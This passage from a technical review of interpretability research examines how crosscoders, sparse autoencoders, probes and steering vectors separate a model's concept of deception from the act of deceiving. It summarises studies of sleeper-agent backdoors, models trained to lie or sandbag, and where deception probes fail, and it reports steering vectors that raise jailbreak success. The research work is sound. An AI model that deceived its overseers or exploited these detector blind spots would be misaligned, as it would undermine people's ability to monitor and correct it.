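These atoms were selected from a much larger number, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive atoms don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The atoms found also vary between training runs. With exclusive sets of 5 per cent, the Communist Party atom appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism atom appeared in only two. Smaller sets of 1 and 3 per cent missed some of the more detailed Chinese political positions. The method works best for finding candidates to test.

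### Differences from narrow fine-tuning

Two unrelated models differ in many ways, but fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change behaviour while barely changing the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that existing crosscoders, including dedicated ones, miss such changes because they contribute so little to the reconstruction error. Their method therefore adds a loss for the difference between the two activations. If A is the base model and B the fine-tuned one, it is

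$$\Big\lVert (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \notin I_S} z_i (a_i^B - a_i^A) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared atoms, which make up 20 per cent of the dictionary, so only the other 80 per cent can explain the difference. More of the shared atoms than of the others can be active at once.

The training texts also make the difference between the models more prominent. Kassem and colleagues collected replies to general prompts from both models, then ran each reply through both. When the fine-tuned model wrote the reply, the base model's activations come from text that the base model might not have produced.

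They tested the method on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three non-shared atoms with the most extreme relative norms. Steering with these atoms reliably induced or suppressed the trained behaviour. Other crosscoders didn't find atoms with comparable effects, but methods that don't use a sparse dictionary did about as well. A single atom can also combine several topics, as in a model trained on harmful data, where the strongest atom was active on sexual role-play, manipulative persuasion and risky investments.

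### Models without a common origin

The three clusters of relative norms don't appear in every comparison. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its experts. A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared atoms explained about 87 per cent of the variance, but the relative norms didn't form three clear peaks.

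Chaudhari and colleagues counted 910 atoms exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer features of its own. Without separate peaks, however, these counts depend on the cut-offs, which allowed an "exclusive" atom to have a vector up to 60 per cent as long in the other model. The scale of the activations can also affect the counts. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards that model.

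Many of the shared atoms had vectors in the two models whose cosine similarity was near zero or even near $-1$. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that a standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. I find this unconvincing, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same axes, so the same concept could easily have perpendicular vectors. The designated shared atoms had a similarity near 1, but tying their vectors guarantees that. The tying may also be why the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions here and the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7.

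Training can also encourage several models to share dictionary atoms from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each. During training, the models usually have to share the same active atoms, and each model's code must also help reconstruct the activations of the others. In half of the steps, a single model determines which atoms are active, so that the dictionary later works with one model alone. The dictionary retained 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate SAEs explained. On average, it explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 57 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

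All four models used most of its atoms about equally often. Training rewards this, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, so equal use is weak evidence that the models have the same concepts. A better test is to select atoms for each model independently. In that test, the weights of the same atom in different models were still more strongly correlated than those of the best-matched atoms from separate SAEs.

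Not all models are equally suitable for sharing. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connect models through a common space without a sparse code. They first tested whether a linear map could match a candidate model's activations to those of a reference model for the same text. The map succeeded in at least 90 per cent of cases for the models they kept, and in at most 5 per cent for those they rejected.

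### Specific to a model or specific to a behaviour

A model's behaviour can change without the model gaining any exclusive atoms. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which a small student model writes solutions and a teacher model scores every token. They trained crosscoders jointly on the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. An atom counted as exclusive to a model if that model's share of the atom's total decoder norm exceeded one half. The trained student had no exclusive atoms in any of three experiments. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 exclusive atoms, but the student didn't acquire them.

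The decoders therefore show almost no change, and the common code can't show which model made an atom active. Yu and colleagues solved this by putting the same version of the student into both of the encoder's student inputs, with the teacher's input unchanged, so that they could compare the atoms each version uses. For at least 98.2 per cent of the frequently used atoms, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20 per cent. In one experiment, an atom for "Wait" was active 35 per cent less often after training and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" 42 per cent more often, which brought both closer to how often the teacher uses them.

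They conclude that training changed how the student uses existing features without adding new ones. The measurements support the change in use. The absence of new features is less certain, because the activations before and after training differed by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders tend to miss small differences.

Conversely, an exclusive atom need not correspond to a behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that their Communist Party atom implies only that Llama has no directly corresponding direction for the concept, not that Llama lacks it. The sleeper agent's exclusive atoms included some for the deployment tag, which triggers the behaviour but isn't part of it. If both models can do something, the atoms for it may well be shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, translated it into Qwen's activation space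 using only shared atoms, and found that it made Qwen sycophantic too.

Even with an ideal pair of models, the crosscoder might not find the split we want. Suppose a fine-tuned model deceives its users and the base model never does. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$ again stand for the concept of deception and the act of deceiving. When both models process a deceptive reply that the fine-tuned model is writing, only the fine-tuned model is deceiving, so its activation is $a + b$ and the base model's is $a$. When both process a novel about a swindler, both activations are $a$. The crosscoder could use a shared atom $(a, a)$ for the concept and an exclusive atom $(0, b)$ for the behaviour, where each pair lists the base model's vector first.

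But the crosscoder could also keep $(a, a)$ for the novel and use a single atom $(a, a+b)$ for the deceptive reply. This is the absorption problem again: the reply needs one active atom instead of two, and the norms sum to 2.41 instead of 3, so both the $\ell_1$ penalty and BatchTopK favour this solution. On the scale of Minder and colleagues, the combined atom has a relative norm of 0.65, just outside the range for shared atoms and far from the 0.9 needed to count as exclusive. A dedicated crosscoder could put it in the shared set, leaving no exclusive atom for the one thing only the fine-tuned model does.

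## What a shared-concept part and a behaviour-specific part would be, and how to test for them

To judge whether a method has separated the concept of deception from the act of deceiving, we need to define the two components independently of the method. Experimenters usually separate two factors by measuring every combination of them. Here the factors are whether the model represents the concept of deception and whether it deceives anyone.

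| | Model doesn't deceive | Model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Concept not represented | Neutral text, $x_{00}$ | Possibly nothing, $x_{01}$ |
| Concept represented | Reading about a lie, $x_{10}$ | Telling a lie, $x_{11}$ |

Each $x$ is the mean activation in its cell. With all four means, we can compute the effect $c$ of the concept, the effect $b$ of the behaviour and their interaction $i$:

$$c = x_{10} - x_{00}, \qquad b = x_{01} - x_{00}, \qquad i = x_{11} - x_{10} - x_{01} + x_{00}$$

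These add up to the deceiving activation, $x_{11} = x_{00} + c + b + i$. The interaction $i$ is whatever deceiving adds beyond the two separate effects, $c$ and $b$. For example, a network might represent deception more strongly when it is the one deceiving.

### The empty cell

Filling the top right cell requires a model that deceives without representing deception. Such a model may not exist, at least for strategic deception, because a model that tries to cause a false belief presumably represents something about false beliefs.

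A model's deception could come from many small computations with no common representation, in which case its activations while deceiving would contain no concept component. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each of these moves by search, without any internal feature for discovered attacks.

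If the cell is empty, we can't compute $b$ or $i$, only their sum $b + i = x_{11} - x_{10}$. Suppose the mean activations are $(0,0)$ for neutral text, $(2,0)$ for reading about a lie and $(3,2)$ for telling one. The concept's effect is $(2,0)$, and deceiving adds $(1,2)$. Both of these increases appear only when the model deceives, but the 1 points in the concept's direction. We can count that 1 as a stronger concept, which gives the split $(3,0) + (0,2)$, or as behaviour, which gives $(2,0) + (1,2)$.

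The missing mean would tell us more:

| Deceiving without the concept | Behaviour $b$ | Interaction $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $(0,2)$ | $(0,2)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(1,2)$ |

All three rows fit the means we have, and more inputs of the same three kinds wouldn't help us choose between them. Even if we knew the interaction was $(1,0)$, as in the middle row, we could assign it to either component, because it occurs only during deception but lies in the direction of the concept. I think it is safer to report the interaction separately or, if the cell is empty, to report $b + i$ without calling it the behaviour alone.

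Having the model read more varied text could provide indirect evidence. If vivid stories about liars produce activations of $(3,0)$ or $(4,0)$, then the extra 1 is within the concept's normal range. If no story raises the first entry above 2, the extra 1 is more likely to be related to the behaviour.

Statisticians call two effects aliased if the available data can't separate them. In our three cells, the labels "deceives" and "deceives while representing deception" apply to the same inputs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the consequences of aliasing in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If we train a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in the training data.

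Jayabahu used the AUROC to measure how well such probes ranked conversations with rivals. The AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, the probe scored 0.006. The same probe scored 0.994 when evaluated as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the low score does not by itself show that the model was hiding the truth.

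Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the information was still there. They also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to separating the labels. In two other models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes did not reverse and scored 0.815 and 0.969. The training data alone therefore don't determine what such a probe will track. Jayabahu could resolve the ambiguity by adding conversations with rivals, but the corresponding examples may not exist for separating the concept of deception from the act.

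### Cases that are hard to place

A model that quotes a liar represents deception without engaging in it, so quoting belongs in the same category as reading about a lie. Quotations make good comparisons because the same false sentence can appear both as a quotation and as the model's own claim.

Instruction pairs, which Al Zami and colleagues describe as the standard training data for deception probes, compare different cells. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model makes the same statement about the blue whale after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The second prompt introduces the concept of deception and perhaps also the behaviour. If the resulting activations were our $(0,0)$ and $(3,2)$, their difference would contain both effects. A probe along $(3,2)$ scores neutral text 0, reading about a lie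 6, and telling one 13. With a threshold of 6.5, halfway between 0 and 13, reading about a lie is just below the threshold, but a more vivid story at $(2.5, 0)$ scores 7.5 and is flagged.

An honest mistake can produce the same false sentence as a lie, but it belongs with neutral text. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier honesty benchmarks often conflated a lack of knowledge with deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) deliberately leaves intent out of its definition of deception. It checks an agent's report against a record of what the agent did and counts the report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user. An agent that misreads a log and sincerely reports success could therefore count as deceptive. This definition makes sense for protecting users, but it could put honest mistakes among the examples of deception.

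Trained reflexes seem like candidates for the empty cell. Smith and colleagues mention a model that other researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model probably has no aim concerning what Alice believes. However, Smith and colleagues expect such simple forms of deception to have their own mechanisms, so the effect of the Alice reflex may have nothing in common with that of strategic deception. If we put the reflex's activation in the empty cell, we would get a value for $b$, but possibly for the wrong behaviour.

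One way to test whether a behaviour is a reflex is to change the circumstances. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays once it is let out. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. For language models, *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly recommends varying incentives and oversight.

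Role-play is harder to classify because researchers disagree about what it is. In a benchmark prompt that Smith and colleagues examine, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When told that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. But when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They think that prompt changed what the model believed, in which case claiming to be Qwen would not be a lie.

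von Klinski and colleagues instead define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant. By this definition, a model playing a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" lies when it denies that the Earth goes round the Sun. They chose the definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it. The astronomer may well have no thought of deceiving anyone, so the definition might even fill the empty cell, but with falsehood rather than deception as the behaviour.

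### Why the labels may be underdetermined

Smith and colleagues argue that these difficulties have a common cause. To call something strategic deception, we have to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but we observe only its behaviour. With animals, we can usually guess the goal, such as food or safety, and infer the belief from the action. With language models, both are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no action apart from speech, so we can't catch it acting on a belief it denies. Different combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no further fact about which combination is correct.

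They still expect strategic deception to be identifiable in principle, and consider agents that take actions more promising to study than models that only talk. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models that come closer to this. One of them believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. It still uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, and it states the belief in its written reasoning.

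This is much better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so their collection can only include lies that are detectable in some setting. Smith and colleagues similarly object that labels based on written reasoning would count any deception the model doesn't write down as honest.

Wrong labels can greatly change the specific component. If we add a third entry to our activations for writing fiction, the activation is $(2,0,0)$ for reading about a lie, $(3,2,0)$ for deceiving and, say, $(2,0,4)$ for playing a liar in a story. If half of the examples labelled as deceiving are such stories, the mean for that label is $(2.5, 1, 2)$. Subtracting the reading activation leaves a supposedly behaviour-specific component of $(0.5, 1, 2)$, whose largest entry is the one for writing fiction.

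### Recovering planted components

The most direct test of a method is to generate artificial activations from known components and check whether the method recovers them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for this. The first is the average similarity of matched atoms, using the true directions in place of a second training run, and the second measures how well the atoms activate on the right inputs. To test a split, one would also score whether each concept ended up in the right component.

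Such tests can expose failures that the reconstruction error does not reveal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Three common types of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a more realistic set of 16,384 directions, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies. One type of SAE with a more elaborate encoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the true directions.

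Success shows that the method works if activations have the planted structure, but not that a real network's activations do. The empty cell also limits what planting can test. Suppose we plant either a concept that grows from 2 to 3 during deception plus a behaviour of $(0,2)$, or a constant concept plus a behaviour of $(1,2)$. If the weights don't vary from input to input, the two sets of artificial activations are identical, so any method that always gives the same answer for the same data will fail on at least one of them.

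### Agreement between refits and between constraints

On real activations, one can repeat the fit with another random seed or change a constraint that the data don't determine, such as the dictionary size. If fits under two different constraints reconstruct the activations equally well but give different components, the difference comes from the constraints. Agreement between fits is weaker evidence, as it was for repeated SAE runs. It is also better to compare components than atoms, since the atoms within a component can change between fits without harm.

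A measure of agreement should also compare the components' lengths, not just their directions. Our two splits have the shared components $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, with a cosine similarity of 1, and the specific components $(1,2)$ and $(0,2)$, with a similarity of 0.89. These would look like good matches by the usual standards for comparing SAE atoms, although the splits differ in exactly the part we couldn't assign.

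Fits that agree on familiar data can also disagree on other kinds of data. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. For one variant, a probe refitted to it and a probe fitted to another prompt both correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally. On conversations with rivals, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while the other probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

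### Transfer to an unseen behaviour

If a component represents what several kinds of deception share, it should also appear in a kind that researchers left out when they computed it. A component specific to one behaviour should appear in new examples of that behaviour but not in examples of other behaviours.

Existing transfer tests mostly concern probes, and the results are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on false statements about information in the context. The probes also detected models denying a hidden goal, with an AUROC of 0.904–0.997 for five of eight models, but only 0.63 for a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models that had learned to lie in training rather than being told to in a prompt. The median balanced accuracy of detectors that use activations or answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65,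 where 0.50 is chance.

A component can transfer for the wrong reason if the old and new behaviours share something besides the intended concept. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built datasets in which truth and a suspected confounder point in opposite directions. In one, the model has to give the answer to $7 + 6$ in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes they tried scored below chance, which suggests that the probes partly detect whether an answer follows instructions. If a component fails to transfer, it may be wrong, or the two behaviours may have no mechanism in common.

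### Interventions with opposite effects

Detecting a behaviour from a direction in the activations doesn't establish that the network uses that direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) both probed and steered models, and found that detecting deception and controlling it can each succeed without the other. A stronger test is to remove each component separately. Removing the specific component should stop the model from deceiving but leave it able to explain how a swindler fooled his victims. If the shared component is removed instead, the model should still deceive but lose the ability to explain this.

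The second half of this test may be impossible to pass, because if deceiving depends on the concept, removing the concept will stop both even if the split is correct. Adding components has a related problem. If we add $(1,2)$ to a neutral activation, we get an activation for the empty cell, which the network may never produce by itself, so we may learn little from its response about how it normally deceives.

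The test may also fail to distinguish our two splits. Removing $(1,2)$ from the deceiving activation leaves $(2,0)$, and removing $(0,2)$ leaves $(3,0)$. If the network deceives only when the second entry is large, both removals stop the deception and leave the concept in place.

### Controls that remove equal energy

Removing a large component may damage the model simply because it is large. The energy of a component is its squared length, so $(3,0)$ has an energy of 9 and $(0,2)$ has an energy of 4. A fair control removes a different component with the same energy from the same inputs.

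A random direction may be too weak a control, because the later layers may hardly respond to it. An unrelated component of real activations, such as one for the topic, would be a better control if scaled to the same energy as the component being tested. If removing the control has the same effect as removing the tested component, the effect isn't specific to that component. A larger effect from the tested component still wouldn't rule out that the network is just more sensitive in that direction.

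### Physics networks where the tests disagree

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) applied several of these tests to small networks that solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution there. The researchers trained three networks for each of six equations, and three 512-atom SAEs for each network. For every physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they chose the atom whose weights correlated best with it. They then subtracted that atom's contribution from the network's own activations and recorded where the output changed.

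The atoms failed the test of agreement between refits. Matched atoms from different SAEs for the same network had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, while random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.25. Only 1.5 per cent of the matched atoms exceeded 0.7. The effects of removing atoms looked more reliable. On average, 80 per cent of the change in the output fell within 32 per cent of the positions and times, compared with 59 per cent for principal components. Patil and colleagues report that this localisation was stable and conclude that it belongs to the network rather than to a particular dictionary.

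Both results could be true, since different atoms can have equally concentrated effects. But the researchers compared atoms between SAEs for one network, and localisation between separately trained networks. To show that localisation doesn't depend on the dictionary, they would have to measure it for several SAEs on the same network. They give a standard deviation below 0.05 for four equations, while their table lists 0.11 to 0.33 for all six, perhaps because the table's figures include differences between physical quantities. The localisation measure also records how much of the domain an atom affects but not which part, so two atoms could get the same score for effects in different places.

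A more basic problem is that the activations come from the last layer before the output, and the output is a weighted sum of their entries. Removing an atom therefore changes the output at each point in proportion to how active the atom is there, so a map of its effect only shows where it is active. The sparsity penalty in an SAE's training tends to produce atoms that are active in few places, whereas principal components are usually active almost everywhere. Much of the SAE's advantage over principal components may therefore come from this penalty.

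The control results support the same conclusion. For each chosen atom, Patil and colleagues removed ten others with a similar average weight as controls. Atoms with the same average weight can still differ in energy. For example, an atom with a weight of 1 on every input and one with a weight of 10 on a tenth of the inputs have the same average weight, but mean energies of 1 and 10. Patil and colleagues then subtracted the controls' average score from the chosen atom's, so a negative result favours the chosen atom. The result was slightly negative for two equations and positive for the other four, where it ranged from 0.005 to 0.125. They describe positive values as successes, but by their own formula the control atoms had more concentrated effects for those four equations.

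## What experiments on behaviours in language models have found

Refusal is a convenient behaviour for studying shared and specific components. A model may refuse one request because it is dangerous and another because it infringes copyright, so its activations could contain a component shared by all refusals and a component specific to each reason. Refusal is also easy to measure by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "refuse" and "comply".

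### Removing the decision before comparing the reasons

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used ChatGPT and Gemini to generate 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy. They gave a model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse whatever its policies disallow, and subtracted the two final-token activations. The resulting contrast vector should contain both the decision and the reason for it. They separated these in three steps:

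1. Pool the contrast vectors of all categories and compute their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Choose the two components whose scores correlate most strongly with $\log P(\text{refuse}) - \log P(\text{comply})$. These span the decision subspace.
2. Remove the decision subspace from every contrast vector.
3. For each category, compute the two leading principal components of what is left. These span the category's own subspace.

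The split depends on requiring a category's subspace to be perpendicular to the decision subspace. Suppose the decision contributes $(2, 0)$ to a contrast vector and the category contributes $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their sum is $(2.6, 0.8)$. If the decision subspace is the first axis, the procedure splits this sum into $(2.6, 0) + (0, 0.8)$. It therefore assigns 36 per cent of the category component's energy (its squared length) to the decision.

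Sharma and colleagues also subtract the mean contrast vector before computing the components. As in JIVE, the split then covers only what varies from request to request. It excludes the average difference between refusing and complying, which researchers often use as a refusal direction.

The overlap between two categories is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0005 for random ones. The last column of the table shows the overlap between a category's subspace and the same category's subspace recomputed from resampled requests.

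| Model | Two categories, decision included | Two categories, decision removed | One category, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.402 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.331 |

Sharma and colleagues say the categories look similar at first mainly because they share the decision. The averages support this only for Llama; in the other two models, removing the decision slightly increased the overlap.

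A bigger problem is that, in Llama and Mistral, the subspaces of two different categories overlap about as much as two resampled estimates of the same category's subspace. This comparison is rough, because the resampling figures come from one layer and the between-category figures are averages over twelve layers. With only 60 training requests per category, the estimates may be too noisy to show that a category has anything specific to it.

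The researchers then removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured the change in the log-probability difference. For requests in that category, the difference changed by an average of 4.06 in Llama, 5.03 in Gemma and 3.11 in Mistral. For requests in the other categories, it changed by 3.71, 4.73 and 2.99. Removing one category's subspace therefore affects the other categories nearly as much as its own. However, this experiment used subspaces computed without step 2, so much of the common effect could come from the decision to refuse.

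Random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, but this is a weak control, as discussed in the previous section, because a random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 1/2,048 of an activation's energy.

How much the categories seem to share also depends on the number of dimensions per category. In one layer of Gemma, removing one dimension changed the category's own requests by 2.1 and other categories' requests by 1.2. With two dimensions the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1. The results also depend on the size of the decision subspace. In Llama, the correlation between two categories' overlap and their effects on each other was 0.54 after removing one decision direction and 0.02 after removing four.

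### Two private parts that are the same

Sharma and colleagues also split pairs of categories directly into shared and private parts. They match the directions of one subspace with those of the other and treat a matched pair of unit vectors $p$ and $q$ as shared if the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. The shared direction is that of $p + q$, and whatever remains of each vector is private:

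$$p - \tfrac12(p+q) = \tfrac12(p - q), \qquad q - \tfrac12(p+q) = \tfrac12(q - p)$$

These remainders are the same vector with opposite signs, so removing one category's private direction also removes the other's. If both dimensions of the two subspaces count as shared, the two private subspaces are identical.

For deceptive and harmful requests in Llama, both dimensions counted as shared. Removing the part private to deceptive requests changed the log-probability difference by 1.68 and 2.30, and removing the part private to harmful requests changed it by 1.67 and 2.27. Sharma and colleagues warn that their decomposition isn't canonical. Here it amounts to taking the mean of two conditions as the shared component.

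### Kinds of refusal and kinds of sycophancy

The researchers repeated the analysis on eight categories from existing collections of harmful requests. In one layer of Llama, the subspace for disinformation and deception overlapped with that of every other category by 0.39 to 0.44. The overlaps were at most 0.10 in Gemma and 0.08 in Mistral. Requests in the disinformation and deception category involve the concept of deception because they ask for help deceiving someone, but the model is deciding whether to refuse rather than deceiving anyone itself.

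One experiment on sycophancy, defined as agreeing with what the user states even if it is false, compared statements about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. The subspaces for factual subjects such as mathematics and science tended to overlap strongly with each other, and the subspace for opinions overlapped less with them. Agreeing with a false claim may therefore differ from agreeing with an opinion. The subspaces may also partly reflect the subjects themselves, since statements about mathematics and science have more in common with each other than with opinions, whether or not the model is being sycophantic.

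All these comparisons are between kinds of refusal or between kinds of sycophancy. They don't measure how much refusal and sycophancy have in common.

### Directions that every task uses

Whole tasks, such as arithmetic, commonsense questions and physical reasoning, could also share a component. To find one, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, gave models with about seven billion parameters 128 prompts per task and recorded activations only while the models generated their answers token by token. They subtracted each task's mean, pooled the activations and kept enough principal components to account for most of the variance.

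If $v_{t,i}$ is the variance of task $t$ along component $i$, the task's relative use of that component is

$$r_{t,i} = \frac{v_{t,i}}{\sum_j v_{t,j}}$$

By default, a component counts as shared if $r_{t,i}$ is at least 0.001 for every task. "Shared" here means that activations vary along the same directions, as in the "same subspace" definition earlier in the report. A shared direction may represent different things in arithmetic and in physical reasoning.

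The shared subspace had only a few per cent of the layer's dimensions. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the data within each task, almost no components passed the test, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the subspace during text generation greatly reduced the model's accuracy. In one multiple-choice question about the price of newspapers, the correct answer went from leading by 1.08 to trailing by 3.30.

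Such a subspace is likely to carry a lot of energy, partly because of the selection rule. A component with little variance can't account for much of the variance in every task. The researchers therefore compared it with subspaces that were not shared but had the same number of dimensions and the same removed energy,

$$E(Q) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert QQ^T x \rVert_2^2$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. Removing these control subspaces left accuracy near its normal level. This is much better evidence than a comparison with random planes.

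One way the experiments match the control's energy is to change the strength $\alpha$ of the intervention, which subtracts $\alpha QQ^T x$ from the activation. If the control subspace contains a quarter as much energy as the subspace being tested, it needs $\alpha = 2$. But that reverses the control component instead of removing it, so the two interventions differ in more than direction. Adding dimensions to the control subspace matches the energy without reversing the component, but then the subspaces differ in size.

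The subspace is chosen after subtracting each task's mean, but it is removed from the full activations, including the mean. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing a constant that later layers depend on. Setting the component to its average instead of zero would help separate this damage from the damage caused by removing the component's variation.

Shao and colleagues also recomputed the subspace with one task left out, and removing this new subspace still harmed that task, as one would expect from a shared component. A subspace computed from the last token of the prompt often had much weaker effects on text generation. What counts as shared therefore depends on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating text.

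Removing the shared subspace leaves more than the directions specific to a single task. A direction used by all tasks but one fails the test for being shared, so it stays in the remainder.

### The part of a steering vector that weakens refusals

A steering vector is often the difference between the mean activations for examples with and without a behaviour, and it may contain more than researchers intended. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) studied vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Adding these vectors made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests when a user tried to get round the models' safeguards.

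An obvious remedy is to remove the known refusal direction from the steering vector, but this helped only a little. Li and Kasneci therefore learned a separate direction for each steering vector $v$. Given a unit vector $r$, they replace $v$ by

$$v - (r \cdot v)\, r$$

and rescale the result to the original length. They choose $r$ to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, subject to two limits. The edited vector must change the model's output on relevant prompts by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ compared with the original vector, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests.

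| Average success rate of attacks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the edited vectors had 105 per cent of their original intended effect for the smaller Qwen model, 113 per cent for Llama and 88 per cent for the larger Qwen model. Li and Kasneci suggest that values above 100 per cent mean the removed part was competing with the intended one. Rescaling could also explain them. If $r$ and $v$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, what remains has 80 per cent of the original length, so restoring the length makes it 25 per cent stronger.

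The limits determine how the split divides shared from specific components. The researchers varied $\varepsilon$ for the power-seeking vector in the larger Qwen model and found the following changes relative to no steering.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Attack success, percentage points | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +9.85 | +1.64 |
| 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 |
| 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 |
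| 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 |

Even the strictest tolerance removes the whole increase in successful attacks and reduces the intended effect by only 7 per cent. This is good evidence that most of the harm to safety can be separated from the behaviour. But looser tolerances put more of the behaviour into the removed part, and the data don't show which tolerance is correct.

The removed part may also do more than cause the harm. Against one type of automated attack, adding the original vectors to the smaller Qwen model raised the success rate by 16.2 points and subtracting them lowered it by 11.5, roughly as expected if the effect were proportional to the strength. The edited vectors lowered the success rate whether Li and Kasneci added them (by 19.2 points) or subtracted them (by 31.8). A proportional effect would change sign, so these vectors make refusals more likely in some other way. The objective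 encourages this because it rewards refusals beyond the normal level.

The learned directions for different behaviours were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Corrigibility and self-awareness were the closest pair. The share of one direction's squared length that is orthogonal to the other is 29 per cent at a cosine of 0.84 and 94 per cent at 0.24.

To test whether the common part is useful by itself, the researchers averaged the three directions and removed the average from a new steering vector for sycophancy. The original vector raised the success rate of attacks by 10.6 points, and the vector without the average direction raised it by 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned specifically for this vector brought the rate 5.5 points below normal. The shared direction therefore transfers only partly to an unseen behaviour.

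It isn't clear how much of the remaining difference is due to the behaviours. Each search starts from a random direction and the problem is not convex, so two searches for the same behaviour could also find different directions. A cosine of 0.6 between the directions for two behaviours would be little evidence that the behaviours differ if repeated searches for one behaviour also gave directions with a cosine of only 0.6.

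### Showing a behaviour and being about to produce it

Reading about a lie and preparing to tell one both involve deception, but only the second leads directly to lying. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, studied a similar distinction for simpler behaviours. They computed steering vectors for mentioning a given thing (such as a cat or coffee), adopting a style, refusing and giving nonsensical answers. They varied the text and the tokens from which they took the activations, but applied the resulting vectors in the same way.

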